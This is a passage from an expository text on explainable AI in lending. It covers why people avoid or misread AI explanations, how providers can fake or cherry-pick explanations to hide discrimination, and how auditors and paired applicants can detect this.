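People can also protect themselves by not reading an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested whether people would seek an AI's predictions and its explanations equally. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender that was about to issue real loans of $10,000.

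The participants were members of the public recruited through the website Prolific. Each saw profiles of two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by the AI and the other high risk. Under the preregistered design in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), they could follow the AI and approve only one loan, or override it and approve both. If the lender randomly drew a participant's response, that response decided what happened to the real borrowers.

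Chan varied three things that matter here:

- The bonus. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, gives the amounts. Some participants received a fixed $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid.
- The borrowers' details. Most participants saw that the two borrowers differed in race and gender. Others saw an irrelevant difference instead, namely whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even.
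- The explanation. One version described in vague terms how a neural network predicts risk. Another added SHAP attributions for the financial features, and a third also included attributions for race and gender.

When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profitable recommendation. Altiorem puts the increase at 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies a rise from roughly 18% to 26%, so most participants still followed the AI. The result held when Chan controlled for how accurate participants thought the predictions were, which suggests that they did not override the AI merely because they thought it was wrong.

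Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that when participants had the choice, about 80% chose to see the risk scores but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction and to avoid the explanation. Where Chan presented the explanation as a check on fairness, the gap in avoidance was about 10 points according to the institute and 8.8 according to Altiorem.

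These participants had a financial reason to want good information, and an explanation might have helped them judge the prediction. Chan interprets their behaviour as willful ignorance. Someone who sees only "high risk" can refuse the loan, improve her chance of a bonus and still think of herself as fair. Once she reads that the score depends partly on the borrower's race, she has to give up either the better chance of a bonus or her belief that she is fair.

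Changes in the gap support this interpretation. It shrank when Chan described the explanation as purely financial, and almost disappeared when phone numbers replaced race and gender. If participants had just disliked reading or wanted to save time, they should have avoided those explanations as well.

Other people did not readily accept this kind of ignorance as an excuse. In a further part of the experiment, participants could pay a small amount to reduce someone else's bonus. According to Altiorem, they took away an average of 13.3% of the earnings of people who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher when those people had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had influenced the score.

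Chan's experiment shows that when an explanation exposes a wrong, some people who see it will act on it, even against their own interest. But if reading the explanation is optional, people can leave it unread and use that as an excuse for the same wrong. A lender could give every officer a button marked "Why?" and truthfully tell a regulator that its system is explainable, while paying bonuses that discourage officers from pressing the button. The wording of the explanation also matters, since one that lists only financial features is close to the kind that reassured people in Schoeffer and colleagues' study.

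The experiment is reported in a working paper, and its participants were not professional loan officers. A dollar is a small temptation compared with a banker's bonus, but a real officer also faces colleagues, auditors and laws against discrimination. The experiment does not show whether these pressures would make her more careful to look or more anxious to avoid leaving a record that she knew.

Chan's second experiment left out fairness and found another reason why people neglect explanations. Participants judged a loan that an AI had labelled high risk. The borrower had a two-year gap in employment, which might have caused the label, and participants stated how much they would pay to find out whether it had. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate full-time.

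This information should have made the explanation more valuable. A participant who knows about the certificate can discount the label if the gap caused it, but has less reason to doubt the label if something else did. She can find out which only by reading the explanation. Yet the amount people were willing to pay for it fell by 25.6% after they heard about the certificate, and rose by 23.7% only when Chan guided them through the reasoning. A lender should therefore be cautious about dropping explanations just because its officers rarely open them.

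### What readers add to a true explanation

People who do read an explanation may believe it answers questions that it leaves open. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people online. They used two simple models, logistic regression and a decision tree, so that every explanation was faithful and any misreading had to be the reader's. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it specified and one about something it did not.

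The table applies the four types of explanation from the experiment to the loan example. The last column illustrates what can go wrong.

| Explanation | What it tells the applicant | What he may wrongly add |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance: "Debts count most" | How heavily the model relies on each feature | Paying off some debt will be enough for approval |
| Decision surface: a chart of income and debt, with the approved area shaded | Which combinations of the two the model approves | Nothing else can change the result |
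| Counterfactual: "With monthly debts of €600, we would have approved the loan" | One change that would have reversed the refusal | Debts were the most important feature |
| Model architecture: the whole decision tree | The rules for all applicants | The first question in the tree decided his case |

Feature importance and the decision surface were easier for participants to understand than counterfactuals and model architectures, but also more likely to be misread. When a question concerned something the explanation left open, participants who misread the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

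This is a problem for a lender that tests its letters by asking customers whether they are clear. The format customers find clearest may also lead them to the most false conclusions, and the customers with false beliefs may be the most satisfied. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits openly and combining complementary explanations. A lender could add this sentence to a letter with the €600 counterfactual: "This does not mean that your debts were the main reason for our decision." The experiment did not test whether applicants would notice such a sentence.

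*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* gives a more serious example of misreading, in which a judge throws out a plea agreement after reading an explanation of an AI's prediction. The model had predicted a low risk of reoffending, and the explanation lists the defendant's unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record as the most important features. The judge takes the list as evidence against the defendant, but a feature can be important to a prediction without moving it in the direction a reader expects.

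### Professionals and charts that made no sense

Experience with machine learning does not prevent people from misreading explanations. MIT Technology Review reports on a study in which Harmanpreet Kaur, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and co-authors gave 11 AI professionals at Microsoft a model trained on income data from the 1994 US census. The participants also received two popular tools that show a model's behaviour in charts, one of which used SHAP. Their tasks resembled data scientists' ordinary work.

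The charts sometimes helped participants notice missing values in the data. More often, participants trusted the charts too much or misread them, and some could not describe what a chart showed. The tools also made them more willing to deploy the model, even when they felt something was wrong with it. This remained true when the researchers had manipulated the output so that the explanations made no sense. Kaur was surprised to see people "justify oddities in the data by creating narratives that explained them".

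Eleven people from one company are a small sample, so the researchers also surveyed about 200 machine-learning professionals recruited through mailing lists and social media. They found similar confusion and misplaced confidence. Many respondents were happy to use the charts to decide whether to deploy a model but admitted they did not understand the mathematics behind the charts.

The result also matters to refused applicants, who never see such a chart, because a developer who can invent an explanation for any chart will not notice when the program that explains the applicants' refusals has failed.

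### Signs that a reviewer can look for

Two typologies help to organise a review. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* lists seven reasons explanations can cause harm: they can be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked. Bove and colleagues sort failures by source. Some come from the model or the explanation program, such as when two methods contradict each other. The rest come from the reader, who may have wanted a different kind of explanation, find that a correct one conflicts with what she knows, or draw biased conclusions from it.

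Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness first, because developers can do this without users and identifying other problems depends on it. An explanation that passes this check can still excuse a decision or mislead its reader. The table lists signs of this, with a check for each. The signs are based on the two typologies and the experiments above, and nobody has validated them as a set.

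| Sign | What may be wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The text would suit any applicant | It has no content | Attach it to an approval and see whether it still fits |
| It states an aim, such as consistency | It answers a different question from the reader's | Write down what the reader asked and look for the answer |
| Every feature named looks respectable | A proxy may carry the bias | Compare outcomes and errors between groups |
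| The explanation seems to point the opposite way from the output | The reader may miss what the model predicted | Show someone the explanation alone and have her guess the output |
| Readers are sure of something the text leaves open | They have filled the gap themselves | Offer them statements with "cannot tell" as an answer |
| Officers see the score but rarely open the explanation | They may prefer not to know | Compare officers with and without a bonus tied to the result |

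The first check rules out "Our model assessed 21 factors", which would fit an approval equally well. "Your monthly debts of €900 were too high in relation to your income of €2,500" passes because it would make no sense in a letter of approval. It could still be unfaithful, which is why the technical tests come first.

Length can also distract a reviewer. Bove and colleagues cite research in which people found longer explanations more plausible than shorter ones. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes a lender that sends a refused applicant the 100 most important features, although a counterfactual would have told him that another $200 of income was enough. If a reviewer can delete most of an explanation without losing anything its recipient could use, the deleted part was probably there to impress the recipient.

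Bove and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation may contradict what an expert knows because the model has a fault, and that her surprise can help her find it. If an officer objects that the system counts a long career with one employer against an applicant, the reviewer should investigate the model before rewriting the explanation. Bove and colleagues also cite evidence that people tend to ignore information that conflicts with their past experience, so a lack of complaints does little to show that the model is sound.

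To test whether officers read the explanations they receive, a reviewer can borrow the method of Kaur and co-authors. She takes applications that are already settled, swaps some of the explanations between applicants, and asks the officers to decide the cases as usual. An officer who reads about a mortgage the applicant doesn't have should object. If most officers accept the swapped explanations, improving the attribution method will not help them, because they are not using the explanations to check anything.

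## Detecting explanations made to deceive

A lender that checks its own explanations usually wants to find the faults, but one that sends out fraudulent explanations already knows about them and hopes nobody else will notice. Outsiders then have to do the checking, with much less information than the lender has.

### Who gains from a false explanation

Facebook added a button to its advertisements that tells users why they are seeing the ad. Goga, Mislove and colleagues audited these explanations in 2018. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) reports that the audit found them incomplete and sometimes misleading, and that the auditors suspected a dishonest service could hide a sensitive feature by naming a very common one. Suppose an advertiser pays to reach people over 25 who have looked for depression treatments. The explanation "You are over 25" would be true, but it would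 leave out the part the user might object to. Incomplete explanations do not prove an intention to deceive, since Facebook may only have wanted to keep the text short.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, describes what a provider could gain from manipulating explanations. The most studied motive is avoiding liability, which includes fairwashing. A carmaker could also choose the explanation of a crash that attributes it to the weather or the driver. Other providers might want to spread their beliefs. A campaign group with a model of how well immigrants integrate could publicise the effect of language skills and leave out the effect of government support. Others want money. A rejected job applicant might read that he would have reached the next round if he had known the programming language Python, next to an advertisement for a Python course.

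A lender could discriminate through its explanations while its network treats everyone equally. Goethals and colleagues imagine a provider that tells its preferred applicants to make a small change, such as borrowing slightly less, and tells the others to raise their income enormously. Testing the network for bias would not detect this, so an auditor would have to compare the explanations and measure how much each group is told to change.

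Employees can also gain from deceptive explanations. *Deceptive AI Explanations*, by Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, mentions a bank employee who refuses a loan to someone she dislikes and uses a made-up explanation to blame the model. All these cases except Facebook's are hypothetical, so they show why providers might deceive but not how often they do.

### Why a false explanation can look right

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove in *How do I fool you?* that a false explanation of a network can still predict its outputs correctly. Suppose a lender's network refuses people from a certain minority because of their ethnicity. In the lender's data, everyone from that minority rents from the same housing association, and nobody else does. The explanation "We refuse tenants of this association" then predicts every decision correctly, although the network does not use the landlord as a feature.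 Real features rarely match this closely, but the proof also covers cases where other features predict the forbidden one, here ethnicity, well but not perfectly.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested the effect on law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions. They built a model that predicted whether defendants would flee or reoffend, and made it use race and gender, which the students had said should play no part. In the main test, each of the 41 students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations. Each explanation agreed with the model on 97% to 99% of cases.

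| What the student saw | Would trust the model enough to deploy it |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation that included race and gender | 10% |
| An explanation without race and gender | 70% |
| The same, but with features the students expected, such as earlier failures to appear in court | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so 88% means eight or nine people, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. The researchers had also warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

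A provider may be able to mislead users without saying anything false. Goethals and colleagues point out that explanation methods often disagree, so a provider can pick whichever defensible explanation suits it. They ran several programs that produce counterfactuals on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. In one counterfactual he needed a bank account, in another he needed other investments, and in a third all 14 of his features changed. A lender could send any of these and truthfully say its software produced it.

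### How often people are deceived

Schneider and colleagues showed people film reviews that a network had classified as positive or negative, with the words that supported the classification highlighted. In some cases they reported the opposite of the network's real output and highlighted words that supported the false report. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the classification was correct. The 140 people whose answers the researchers kept gave true classifications an average of 3.74 and false ones 3.58. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), so the group as a whole could tell them apart slightly, but a gap of 0.16 is little help to one person judging one case. The averages also don't show what share of people were deceived. Because no group saw false classifications without highlighting, the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations affected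 the ratings.

Danry and colleagues did include that comparison. Their 589 participants each rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, as true or false on a five-point scale. An AI system then gave its verdict, with or without an explanation, and participants could revise their ratings. False verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation. A tendency to think carefully did not reliably protect participants, but they found explanations less credible when the reasons did not support the conclusion.

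Checking whether an explanation is logically valid protects people only against bad logic. Suppose a lender says, "Your debts exceed 35% of your income, and we refuse everyone above 35%." The argument is valid even if the lender has no such rule.

In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 people saw an AI's answers to 40 questions, 30 of them wrong, and every answer came with a persuasive explanation. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. That reason was the explanation in about 65% of cases, whether the answer was right or wrong.

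| Main reason for the rating | Average trust, answer right | Average trust, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People who relied on the explanation could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. But they probably relied on it when they did not know the answer, so these were the questions they were least able to judge anyway. The average trust rating, 4.5 out of 7, was also only lukewarm. Since every answer had an explanation, the experiment cannot show whether people would have trusted the wrong answers less without one.

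Explanations that sounded like a neutral expert generally did better than flattering or emotional ones, so a fraudulent letter may not sound suspicious to an applicant.

### What one applicant cannot find out

Le Merrer and Trédan compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who illegally turns a man away because of his skin colour but tells him that the club does not admit people in white shoes. The man knows that his shoes are white and that he was refused entry, but he cannot see whether the bouncer admits other people in white shoes.

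Their argument assumes a provider that has to meet demanding standards. It must always give an explanation, the explanation must fit the applicant's real data, and it must lead to the decision he received. It must also have the form of a rule, "anyone with these features gets this result". Even so, one applicant cannot catch a lie:

1. The lender decides with a model that uses a forbidden feature, such as nationality.
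2. For any single refusal, there is some model that ignores nationality and would also have refused this applicant.
3. The lender can explain that second model instead of its own.
4. The applicant sees a true description of his finances and a rule that leads to his refusal, exactly as he would if the lender were honest.

The second step is easy to satisfy. If a model can only approve or refuse, exactly half of all possible models that ignore nationality refuse this applicant, because each model that refuses him can be paired with one that makes the opposite decisions and approves him.

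This proves that one user cannot verify Facebook's advertisement explanations from a single explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan put it more strongly, saying it proves that the explanations cannot be trusted. But users of an honest service also have no way to tell that it is honest.

### How two applicants can expose the lie

The bouncer's explanation is shown to be false when he lets in someone else wearing white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair, because the provider treats them differently even though they are alike in every feature it admits to using.

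Suppose Anna and Ben each earn €2,500 a month and pay €900 on existing debts, or 36% of income. The lender refuses Anna and writes that it refuses everyone whose debt payments exceed 35% of income. It then approves Ben. His approval shows that the stated rule is false, because the rule would have excluded him too. If Anna and Ben also match in every other feature the lender admits to using, then an undisclosed feature must have made the difference, and if they differ only in nationality, that feature is nationality.

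They should apply at the same time, because the lender could otherwise say it had changed its model between the two applications. The test also requires a specific explanation. If Anna's letter gives only "ratio of debt to income" as the reason, as American law allows, Ben's loan doesn't contradict it, since the lender never claimed this ratio always leads to refusal. A counterfactual is easier to test. If the lender tells Anna it would have approved her with debts of €600 and everything else the same, it has to approve an applicant who fits that description.

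Le Merrer and Trédan prove that whenever a model uses a hidden feature, at least one such pair exists, but finding it is harder. They trained 30 small neural networks on German credit records with 24 features and treated four as forbidden: employment, age, sex and marital status, and being a foreign worker. For 50 people who were not in the training data, they replaced each person's forbidden features with those of each of the other 49 in turn and counted how often the decision changed.

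If a share p of pairs exposes the lie, the chance of finding at least one in n pairs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With all four features swapped, p was 4.25%, so an investigator would need about 24 pairs on average to find the first contradiction. She would need to check more pairs before she could conclude, having found no contradictions, that the lender is probably honest. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 pairs for 99% confidence, but by the formula their counts correspond to 99.9%, and 107 pairs are enough for 99%. They also seem to have swapped the counts for employment and age. The table corrects both.

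| Features swapped | Pairs that expose the lie | Pairs needed for 99% | Pairs needed for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |
| Foreign worker | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user has little hope of detecting the lie. But the number of pairs an investigator needs to detect it depends on how much the lender discriminates. Suppose the lender approves 60% of citizens and only 30% of foreigners with the same finances, and would approve any of these foreigners if they were citizens. Then 30% of pairs expose the lie, and an investigator needs 13 pairs for a 99% chance of detecting it. If the lender approves 59% of the foreigners, only 1% of pairs expose the lie, and the investigator needs 459. A consumer group with a few dozen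 volunteers could therefore catch severe discrimination but would probably miss slight discrimination.

In practice she may not know which features the lender uses. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a count of up to 893 features used to place advertisements on Facebook, and nobody can find two users who match on nearly all of them. She could invent profiles instead, but the service may notice them or limit the number of queries, and a false loan application can be a crime.

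### What detection software can add

Schneider and colleagues looked for signs of deception in the explanations themselves. Some lies, however, can be detected only with independent knowledge of the subject. For example, if a system always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, with matching explanations, nobody can detect the lie without knowing what a cat is.

A neural network learned to classify new explanations from examples labelled as honest or deceptive. Its accuracy exceeded 90% when the distortion was large enough, but rarely exceeded 60% when it was slight, compared with 50% for guessing. An investigator will rarely have labelled examples, because a dishonest lender does not disclose which of its letters are deceptive.

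Their other approach needs no labels:

1. Collect many of the provider's decisions and explanations.
2. Train a set of models to imitate the decisions. Schneider and colleagues used 35.
3. Explain the same decisions with each imitation, using the method the provider claims to use.
4. Check whether the provider's explanations differ from the average by more than the imitations' explanations do.

This worked for strong distortions, and one version also detected small omissions reliably. But the imitations have to resemble the provider's model. Even then, a large difference proves only that something is unusual, because an honest lender that chose another baseline for its attributions could differ just as much. The investigator should treat the result as a reason to demand access to the model.

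### What an auditor with access can add

Schneider and colleagues want laws that guarantee auditors this access because it makes detection much easier. An auditor can change only the nationality in every past application and count how many decisions change, so she no longer needs to find Anna and Ben. She can also rerun the lender's explanation program and compare the results with the letters that applicants received. This comparison catches invented explanations, including those of the bank employee who blamed the model for her own decision.

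She must first check that the lender has given her the right model. She can start by replaying old decisions, but, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's result suggests, a substitute model can reproduce nearly all of them while using different features. She should therefore also submit altered applications to both the model she was given and the system the lender actually uses, and check that the answers match.

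Selection is harder to catch. If the lender tried five methods and kept the one that ranked income first, the auditor who reruns that method will get the same result as the letter, and the explanation will pass. The auditor can run the other methods and check whether the lender chose the one that hides the problem. A dated record of every method the lender tried would be better evidence. Goethals and colleagues propose that regulators require providers to disclose their method and settings. They admit this would not prevent all manipulation, but it would make it harder to switch methods between applicants.

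A cryptographic proof could give applicants some of this assurance while keeping the model's weights secret. The lender would publish a digital fingerprint of its model and its explanation program. With each letter, it would send a proof that this model made the decision and that this program produced the explanation. The applicant's software could check the proof. Le Merrer and Trédan point to similar protocols that let customers check that a cloud company still has their files or has carried out a calculation. In 2019 they knew of none for explanations and recommended developing them.

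Such a proof would stop a lender from explaining a different model to each applicant. It would not show that the explanation program is faithful, that the lender chose it honestly or that the data are correct. Producing a proof also usually takes far more computing than the calculation it certifies. For SHAP attributions, the proof would have to cover roughly 440 model runs per applicant, while a counterfactual needs only two, one for the real application and one for the altered version.

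### Whether explanations can survive a conflict of interest

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, think that better checking will not solve the problem. They distinguish cooperative settings, where the provider and the recipient want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A company that builds a skin cancer detector wants doctors to understand it. A bank that has refused a loan wants the applicant not to contest the refusal. Their argument concerns the second kind of setting:

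1. People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. A false explanation serves none of these purposes.
2. A complicated model has no single true reason for an output. Every method of explaining it rests on choices that someone could reasonably have made differently.
3. In an adversarial setting the provider makes these choices. It picks the method, the settings and often the data that the method uses for comparison, and it also shapes the model.
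4. It can therefore arrive at an explanation that suits it, and nobody can prove that the explanation is wrong.
5. Testing the explanations does not help much. At best a test shows that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and usually an examiner would learn more by testing the decisions directly.

They conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot serve their legal purpose in such settings. To leave the provider no discretion, one would have to forbid black-box models there.

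Bordt and colleagues also explain why trust between people is a poor guide. A doctor who keeps giving her patients false reasons will eventually lose their trust, so she has a motive to be truthful. A lender has less of a motive to be truthful with a refused applicant, who may deal with it only once.

The lack of a single true reason makes some explanations impossible to disprove, but not all. Nobody can disprove that income was the main reason, because that depends on what "main" means. But the claim that the lender would have approved the loan with debts of €600 is either true or false, and an auditor can check it by running the model once. A lender whose counterfactuals are audited can therefore choose which true ones to show, but can't make up false ones. The Australian applicant's case shows how much freedom this choice leaves the lender, though everything an applicant reads would still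 be true.

Another reply is to take the choice of explanation method away from the provider. Goethals and colleagues accept the distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings, but want governments to agree on a method for each use and independent auditors to enforce it. Whoever chose the method would then not know which applicants it would favour, though the method still wouldn't reveal a true reason where none exists. A determined lender could also adapt its model to the prescribed method, since researchers have built biased models whose explanations look harmless, so the auditor would still have to test the decisions.

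Recipients could also ask for more than one explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six of their participants explore the bail model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. But the group was tiny, and the software gave accurate answers, which a dishonest provider's software would not do.

Bordt and colleagues are right about attributions that a lender calculates and an applicant cannot check. They are also right that decisions are the better evidence. The incoherent pair shows this, because the contradiction lies in how the lender treated Anna and Ben. But without Anna's letter, those decisions would have had nothing to contradict. A specific explanation has some value even if nobody believes it, because it commits the lender to a claim that later decisions can refute.

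### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Every explanation is selective, and even an honest lender hopes its letter will convince. When this becomes manipulation depends on the definition, which philosophers dispute. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Robert Noggle thinks a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator himself considers right. Michael Klenk sees the manipulator as careless, in that he wants a certain effect and does not mind whether his influence helps the other person see her reasons.

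Suppose a lender tests ten wordings of its refusal letter, all of them true, and keeps the one that leads to the fewest appeals. This case shows how these definitions differ.

- On the hidden-influence view this is manipulation if the winning letter works by exploiting a weakness, such as a tendency to give up when a text sounds official, and the applicants do not notice.
- On Noggle's view it is probably not manipulation, because nobody at the lender is trying to give applicants a belief that he considers mistaken.
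- On Klenk's view it is manipulation, because the lender selected the letter for its effect and never asked whether it informs anyone.

Klenk's definition seems the most useful here, because software can select explanations in this way without anyone intending to deceive. The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques is narrower than all three definitions, since it also requires significant harm.

None of these definitions includes a way to check a particular letter. A simple test is whether the explanation would still have its intended effect if the recipient knew why the provider had chosen it. If the lender adds, "We chose this counterfactual because it is the easiest change for you to make," the applicant has no reason to trust the letter less and may trust it more. If the lender instead adds, "We chose this method because the others showed that your address counted against you," the letter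 no longer reassures him, and he has grounds for a complaint. The lender with ten wordings also fails the test, since few applicants would be content to learn that the lender chose their letter because it best discouraged appeals.

The Python advertisement is a mixed case. If the employer adds that the course provider pays for the placement, the applicant still knows that Python would have got him to the next round. But he can no longer rely on the suggestion that this course is his best option, and he has reason to ask whether some other change would have got him there at no cost.

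The test also catches well-meant selection. Goethals and colleagues mention that providers might avoid certain explanations so as not to reinforce stereotypes. An applicant who learned that the lender had left her sex out of its explanation for this reason would rightly feel that it had kept something from her.

Knowing about an influence doesn't always remove it, however. Someone who knows that a lender added statistics to impress her may still be impressed. The test should therefore be whether she would still have good reason to accept the explanation. If it were only whether the explanation would still persuade her, the most robust tricks would pass. The test also doesn't show whether an explanation is true. A lender that sincerely trusts a faulty attribution program can disclose why it chose the program without embarrassment, and its letters will still be wrong.

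Auditors cannot observe a lender's motives directly, but they can ask the lender to state them in writing. The lender could record why it chose its explanation method before it sees results for any real applicant, and include that reason in its letter to the applicant. A dishonest lender could give a false reason, but the auditor can check it against the dates on which the lender tried and rejected other methods.

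## Deciding when to withhold an explanation, and what to give instead

When a lender sends only its decision, applicants receive no explanation that could deceive them or that they could read too much into. But withholding the reasons also protects a lender that has made a mistake or that discriminates. Whether to withhold an explanation depends on what harm it would do, who would be harmed, and whether another form of explanation would avoid that harm.

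### Explanations that make decisions worse

Explanations made lay people, medical students and innovation screeners accept more of an AI's wrong outputs. If a lender's own trial shows that explanations cause more errors among its loan officers than they prevent, the lender has a good reason to stop showing them in that form.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options. An AI model suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The researchers measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI. On easy biographies, the highlights made participants less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. People who don't know the answer have nothing to check the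 explanation against, and this advantage shrank as the biographies got harder. On the hardest ones, participants with highlights accepted slightly more wrong suggestions than those without.

The reversal is only a trend, since the AI was wrong on just 14 biographies, few of them very hard. A real reversal would be awkward for lenders, because the borderline applications that most need an officer's judgement are also hard.

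If explanations make one group's decisions worse, that doesn't justify withholding them from another group. A loan officer decides whether to approve a loan, while a refused applicant decides whether to appeal or what to change. A lender that wants to withhold explanations from applicants on this ground would have to show that explanations make applicants' decisions worse.

### Gaming

Suppose a lender tells refused applicants that it would have approved them if their debt payments had been €600 a month instead of €900. One applicant pays off his car loan. Another transfers his car loan to his brother on paper and gives his brother €300 a month in cash to cover it. Both now report payments of €600, but only the first is better able to repay a new loan.

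The lender can estimate whether its counterfactuals attract too many applicants of the other kind. To take invented numbers, suppose that someone who has really improved brings an expected profit of €500 and someone who only appears to have improved brings an expected loss of €1,500. If s is the share of returning applicants who have really improved, the lender gains when

s × 500 > (1 − s) × 1,500

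so when s is above 75%. It can estimate s from how often returning applicants default. A lender without such figures has only a fear of gaming. The calculation also leaves out what honest applicants lose if nobody tells them how to qualify.

The risk of gaming also depends on the feature. If applicants can easily fake a figure, the lender can ask for proof or stop using that feature. Secrecy is a poor substitute because brokers who see many decisions can work out the rules anyway and sell that knowledge. The case for secrecy is much stronger in fraud detection, where criminals can submit one invented application after another and learn from every reply.

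### Leaked data and copied models

A competitor can use explanations to copy a model. In a linear model, the attribution of a feature, measured against a baseline, is

attribution = coefficient × (applicant's value − baseline value)

Suppose the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is 36%, the baseline is 30%, and the attribution is −0.12. The coefficient must then be −0.12 / 6 = −0.02 per percentage point. Someone who knows the baseline and its score can therefore work out the whole model from one letter if the letter lists all 21 attributions and the applicant differs from the baseline on every feature.

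But withholding the letter would not keep a linear model secret. If the lender reveals exact scores, 22 suitably chosen applications are enough to calculate the 21 coefficients and the constant. A deep network is much harder to copy in either case, since each explanation describes it only for applicants similar to the one who receives it. Copying it takes many queries, while an ordinary applicant makes one or two, so the lender can limit how many applications it accepts from the same source and still explain its decision to everyone else.

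Explanations can also reveal personal data. The loan officer who compares "Alice" with earlier borrowers sees their finances, and in a small town she may recognise them. The lender can avoid this by showing artificial cases or averages over many borrowers. An attacker may also use explanations to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Networks often fit their training records more closely than new ones, and detailed explanations can expose the difference. For a hospital's network, this could reveal that someone had a certain disease. These risks justify removing details, but not hiding from an applicant how the lender used his own data.

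### No time to read

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested AI support under time pressure. They asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers to decide whether patients in 12 simulated emergencies needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI support. In others, a simulated AI summarised the patient's information, with or without a recommendation.

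Participants were more likely to decide correctly with both the summary and the recommendation than with no support. The summary alone did not significantly improve decisions, but its results also did not differ significantly from those of the summary with the recommendation. Neither kind of support slowed participants down. The experiment tested summaries of patient data, not explanations of the AI's output, so it shows only that a team in a hurry can use a short, well-designed display.

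Time pressure mainly justifies delaying an explanation. A trauma team cannot study a heat map during resuscitation but can review it the same evening. A bank that blocks a card payment within a second can tell the customer why a minute later.

### Recipients who do not want one, and explanations for developers

Some people don't want an explanation, including some participants in workshops that Woodruff and colleagues held. A person affected by a decision can decline an explanation, since any claim to one is his. An officer cannot decline it for him, especially if her bonus gives her a reason not to know. Her preferences are also a poor guide to what helps her, because people often dislike the designs that protect them best from an AI's mistakes. An applicant who declines should be able to change his mind, since he may discover only later that something was wrong.

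Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, think the field has paid too much attention to end users. They distinguish "blue" research, which aims at trust, ethics and legal compliance and addresses customers or patients, from "red" research, which helps developers explore and debug models. They want more red research, for these reasons:

- Even popular methods such as SHAP and LIME are hard to understand without technical knowledge.
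- Not every user wants to decipher explanations or is able to.
- Reviewers often expect researchers to test new methods on ordinary users, which makes it difficult to publish advanced tools meant only for developers.
- Complex models need several complementary explanations, and a developer can study these at length.

This is a good argument about research priorities. A developer who finds that the network handles self-employed income incorrectly can fix the problem for every future applicant, while sending one applicant an explanation may achieve nothing. But Biecek and Samek call the two kinds of research complementary, and their argument does not settle what a lender owes its customers. A developer who debugs the network won't notice that a clerk typed €1,500 instead of €2,500 into one applicant's file. She also works for the lender, so she may have no incentive to report a fault that makes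 the lender money.

### What withholding costs

An applicant who is given no reasons can still appeal, but he can only ask the lender to look again. If his income was mistyped as €1,500, a reviewer who sees the same figure will probably reach the same result. If he knows which figures the lender used, he can send a payslip to correct the mistake. The lender can provide some of this protection without explaining how the network weighed the figures, because a list of the applicant's data is enough to expose a typing mistake, though not a fault in the network.

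Withholding an explanation can also be paternalistic, meaning it overrides people's choices for their own good. A hospital acts paternalistically if it refuses a patient's request for an explanation because lay people tend to believe wrong ones. The patient may reasonably prefer to take that risk, and the hospital could warn her about it instead. Withholding the same kind of explanation from a loan officer is different, because it protects the applicant and the lender from the officer's mistakes. An employer may decide what tools its staff use, so a lender that has measured the harm from an explanation does not wrong the officer by removing it from her screen.

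Withholding explanations can help a dishonest provider hide misconduct, and this is the harm that outsiders find hardest to detect. A lender that fears applicants will game its system and one that penalises an ethnic minority can send the same sentence, "For security reasons we cannot give details." Outsiders need a way to distinguish the two that does not rely on the lender's own assurance.

### Making people commit first

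Before withholding an explanation, a provider can try to change how people receive it. One way is to add a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

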